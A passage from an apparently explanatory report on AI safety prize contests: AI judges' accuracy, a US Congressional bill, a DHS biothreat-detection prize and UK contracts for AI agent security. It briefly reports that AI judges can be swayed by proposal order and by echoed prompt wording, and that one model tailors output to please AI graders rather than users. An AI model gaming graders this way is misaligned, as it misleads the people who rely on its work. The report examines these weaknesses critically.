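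AI judges aren't a solution yet. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60 percent of the final pairs, compared with the estimated 77 percent for people. None of the other models did clearly better than chance. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals was reversed. They also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt. Contest entrants could exploit that by repeating the sponsor's wording.

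AI entrants would make the problem worse. Mowshowitz, who helped run the AI Alignment Prize, writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the new OpenAI model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. A contest with AI entrants and AI judges could easily end up rewarding that skill.

All these figures measure how much people agree, not whether the ideas worked. A proposal most researchers dislike might still turn out to be right, and judges who agree could all be wrong.

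Someone has to judge grant proposals too, but a wrongly rejected applicant loses perhaps a few weeks of work, while a wrongly rejected prize entrant can lose a year of research. A funder can also support ten plausible proposals and then give more money to the two that go well, so it doesn't have to be right the first time.

Some open-ended problems can still suit a prize if the sponsor judges entries on a narrower question. In its contest on eliciting latent knowledge, ARC judged only whether a proposal survived the counterexamples ARC had already published.

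### The bill in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed a large new programme of AI prizes, but it probably won't become law this year. Three senators and two representatives introduced the AI Grand Challenges Act in February 2026, after a 2024 version failed to advance, according to FedScoop. AIP's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action in the Senate since then, and PolicySoup's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) shows the House version still in committee. Both versions lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

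PolicyRisk's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) describes contests that the National Science Foundation (NSF) would run, with prizes of at least $1 million for each winner, and at least $10 million for a contest on cancer. Companies would have to be incorporated and mainly based in the United States, and individual winners would have to be citizens or permanent residents, as under the COMPETES law.

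According to congress.wiki, the permitted topics include AI safety and robustness, and NSF would have to publish a problem statement, measures of success and a method of checking results for every contest. These rules are sensible, but for safety they would push NSF towards faults that already have good benchmarks, where AI agents are strongest. The $1 million minimum also poorly suits beginners, who seem to need small early payments.

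A cash prize doesn't come with a contract or a job, so a team that won a safety contest would probably need a grant or a customer to continue.

### The biothreat prize

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is already running an AI prize for software that can find dangerous organisms in genetic data from the environment. This is mainly a biosecurity problem, but it overlaps with AI safety because DHS is worried about threats that people design on computers, which won't match any known organism.

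The challenge accepted entries for five weeks from 8 September 2026, according to the official listing, *Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that it was open to US citizens aged 18 or over and to American companies, universities and national laboratories, and that entrants keep their existing intellectual property.

DHS named eight finalists on 17 November, and they are now building prototypes. Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026) gives the payments at each stage:

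| Stage | What DHS judges | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| One, complete | Written proposals | Up to $10,000 for each of eight finalists |
| Two, under way | Prototypes | Up to $75,000 each for up to three teams |
| Three | Results on a blinded test | Up to $450,000, $150,000 and $74,990 in honourable mentions |

These add up to $979,990, which is $20,000 less than the advertised total, perhaps because DHS had allowed for ten finalists.

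Most of the DHS prize money depends on the best evidence of how well the software works. 69 percent depends on the final test, for which the teams won't know the answers in advance, and only 8 percent on written proposals, which are hard to judge. But DHS wants software that can spot unknown threats, and the test can include only threats the organisers thought of. The results also need careful handling, because an attacker with a copy of the winning software could keep altering an organism's design until the software missed it.

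A finalist with average chances can expect about $122,000 in total from the prize, or seven and a half months' pay for one average AI safety researcher, and most of that would come at the end. Entrants therefore need another source of income, and the finalists are three university teams and five companies. The $150,000 grand prize in an earlier DHS contest on biological threats also went to an established group, a laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital (DHS S&T, 2018).

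A contest of this kind can at least be quick. DARPA opened one in March 2026 on tracing the origin of a biological threat and had awarded the final prizes by 1 July, according to its *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026).

Winners of the DHS prize seem to have better prospects than usual. DHS calls the prize the opening effort in a campaign to build a new detection system. In September, a senior official said the department would make "large investments" in the area, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026). The department plans to hire staff and is considering new test sites in cities such as Austin and Miami. These plans don't guarantee anyone a contract, but the winners will at least have a likely customer, unlike most past winners of AI safety prizes.

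### Britain's competition for contracts

The British government calls its new £100 million scheme a competition, but the winners get research contracts. The government's Sovereign AI unit opened the first four challenges at the end of August 2026. *Government launches competition to use AI to fix public services*, published by Government Business, lists them as productivity in the National Health Service, efficient computing, AI for defence, and security and resilience testing for AI agents.

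Firms in the agent challenge work with the National Cyber Security Centre on assessing and reducing the risks of AI agents. Sovereign AI says contracts will range from £250,000 to £10 million, with most between £1 million and £3 million. A contract in that narrower range is roughly two to seven times the average Alignment Project grant and would pay for several engineers for a year or more. Eastern Eye reports that firms can get money upfront where appropriate, so they don't have to finance the research themselves.

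A contract suits this problem because there is no agreed test for whether an AI agent is secure, and part of the work is to invent one. If the government had offered a prize, it would have had to choose the measure first, and entrants would have built agents to do well on it. The challenge also specifies a problem and lets the firm choose the method. The Air Force results somewhat support this middle course.

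The government has to pick firms before it sees the results, though. According to HTN's *First procurement competitions launch for £100m sovereign AI scheme*, officials and technical experts assess applications, looking for products that are ready to demonstrate. Firms with such products presumably have security staff already, so the scheme may do more to keep people in AI security than to bring in new ones. Only UK-registered start-ups and other small and medium-sized firms can apply, so an academic or student with a good idea would have to start a company or join one.

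Winners keep their intellectual property, and the government hopes to be an early customer that helps them sell to others. Unlike a cash prize, this gives a firm a reason to keep working after the contract ends. It could also draw the firm away from the original problem if other customers want something different. No contract can have run for much more than three months, so it is too early to know which will happen.
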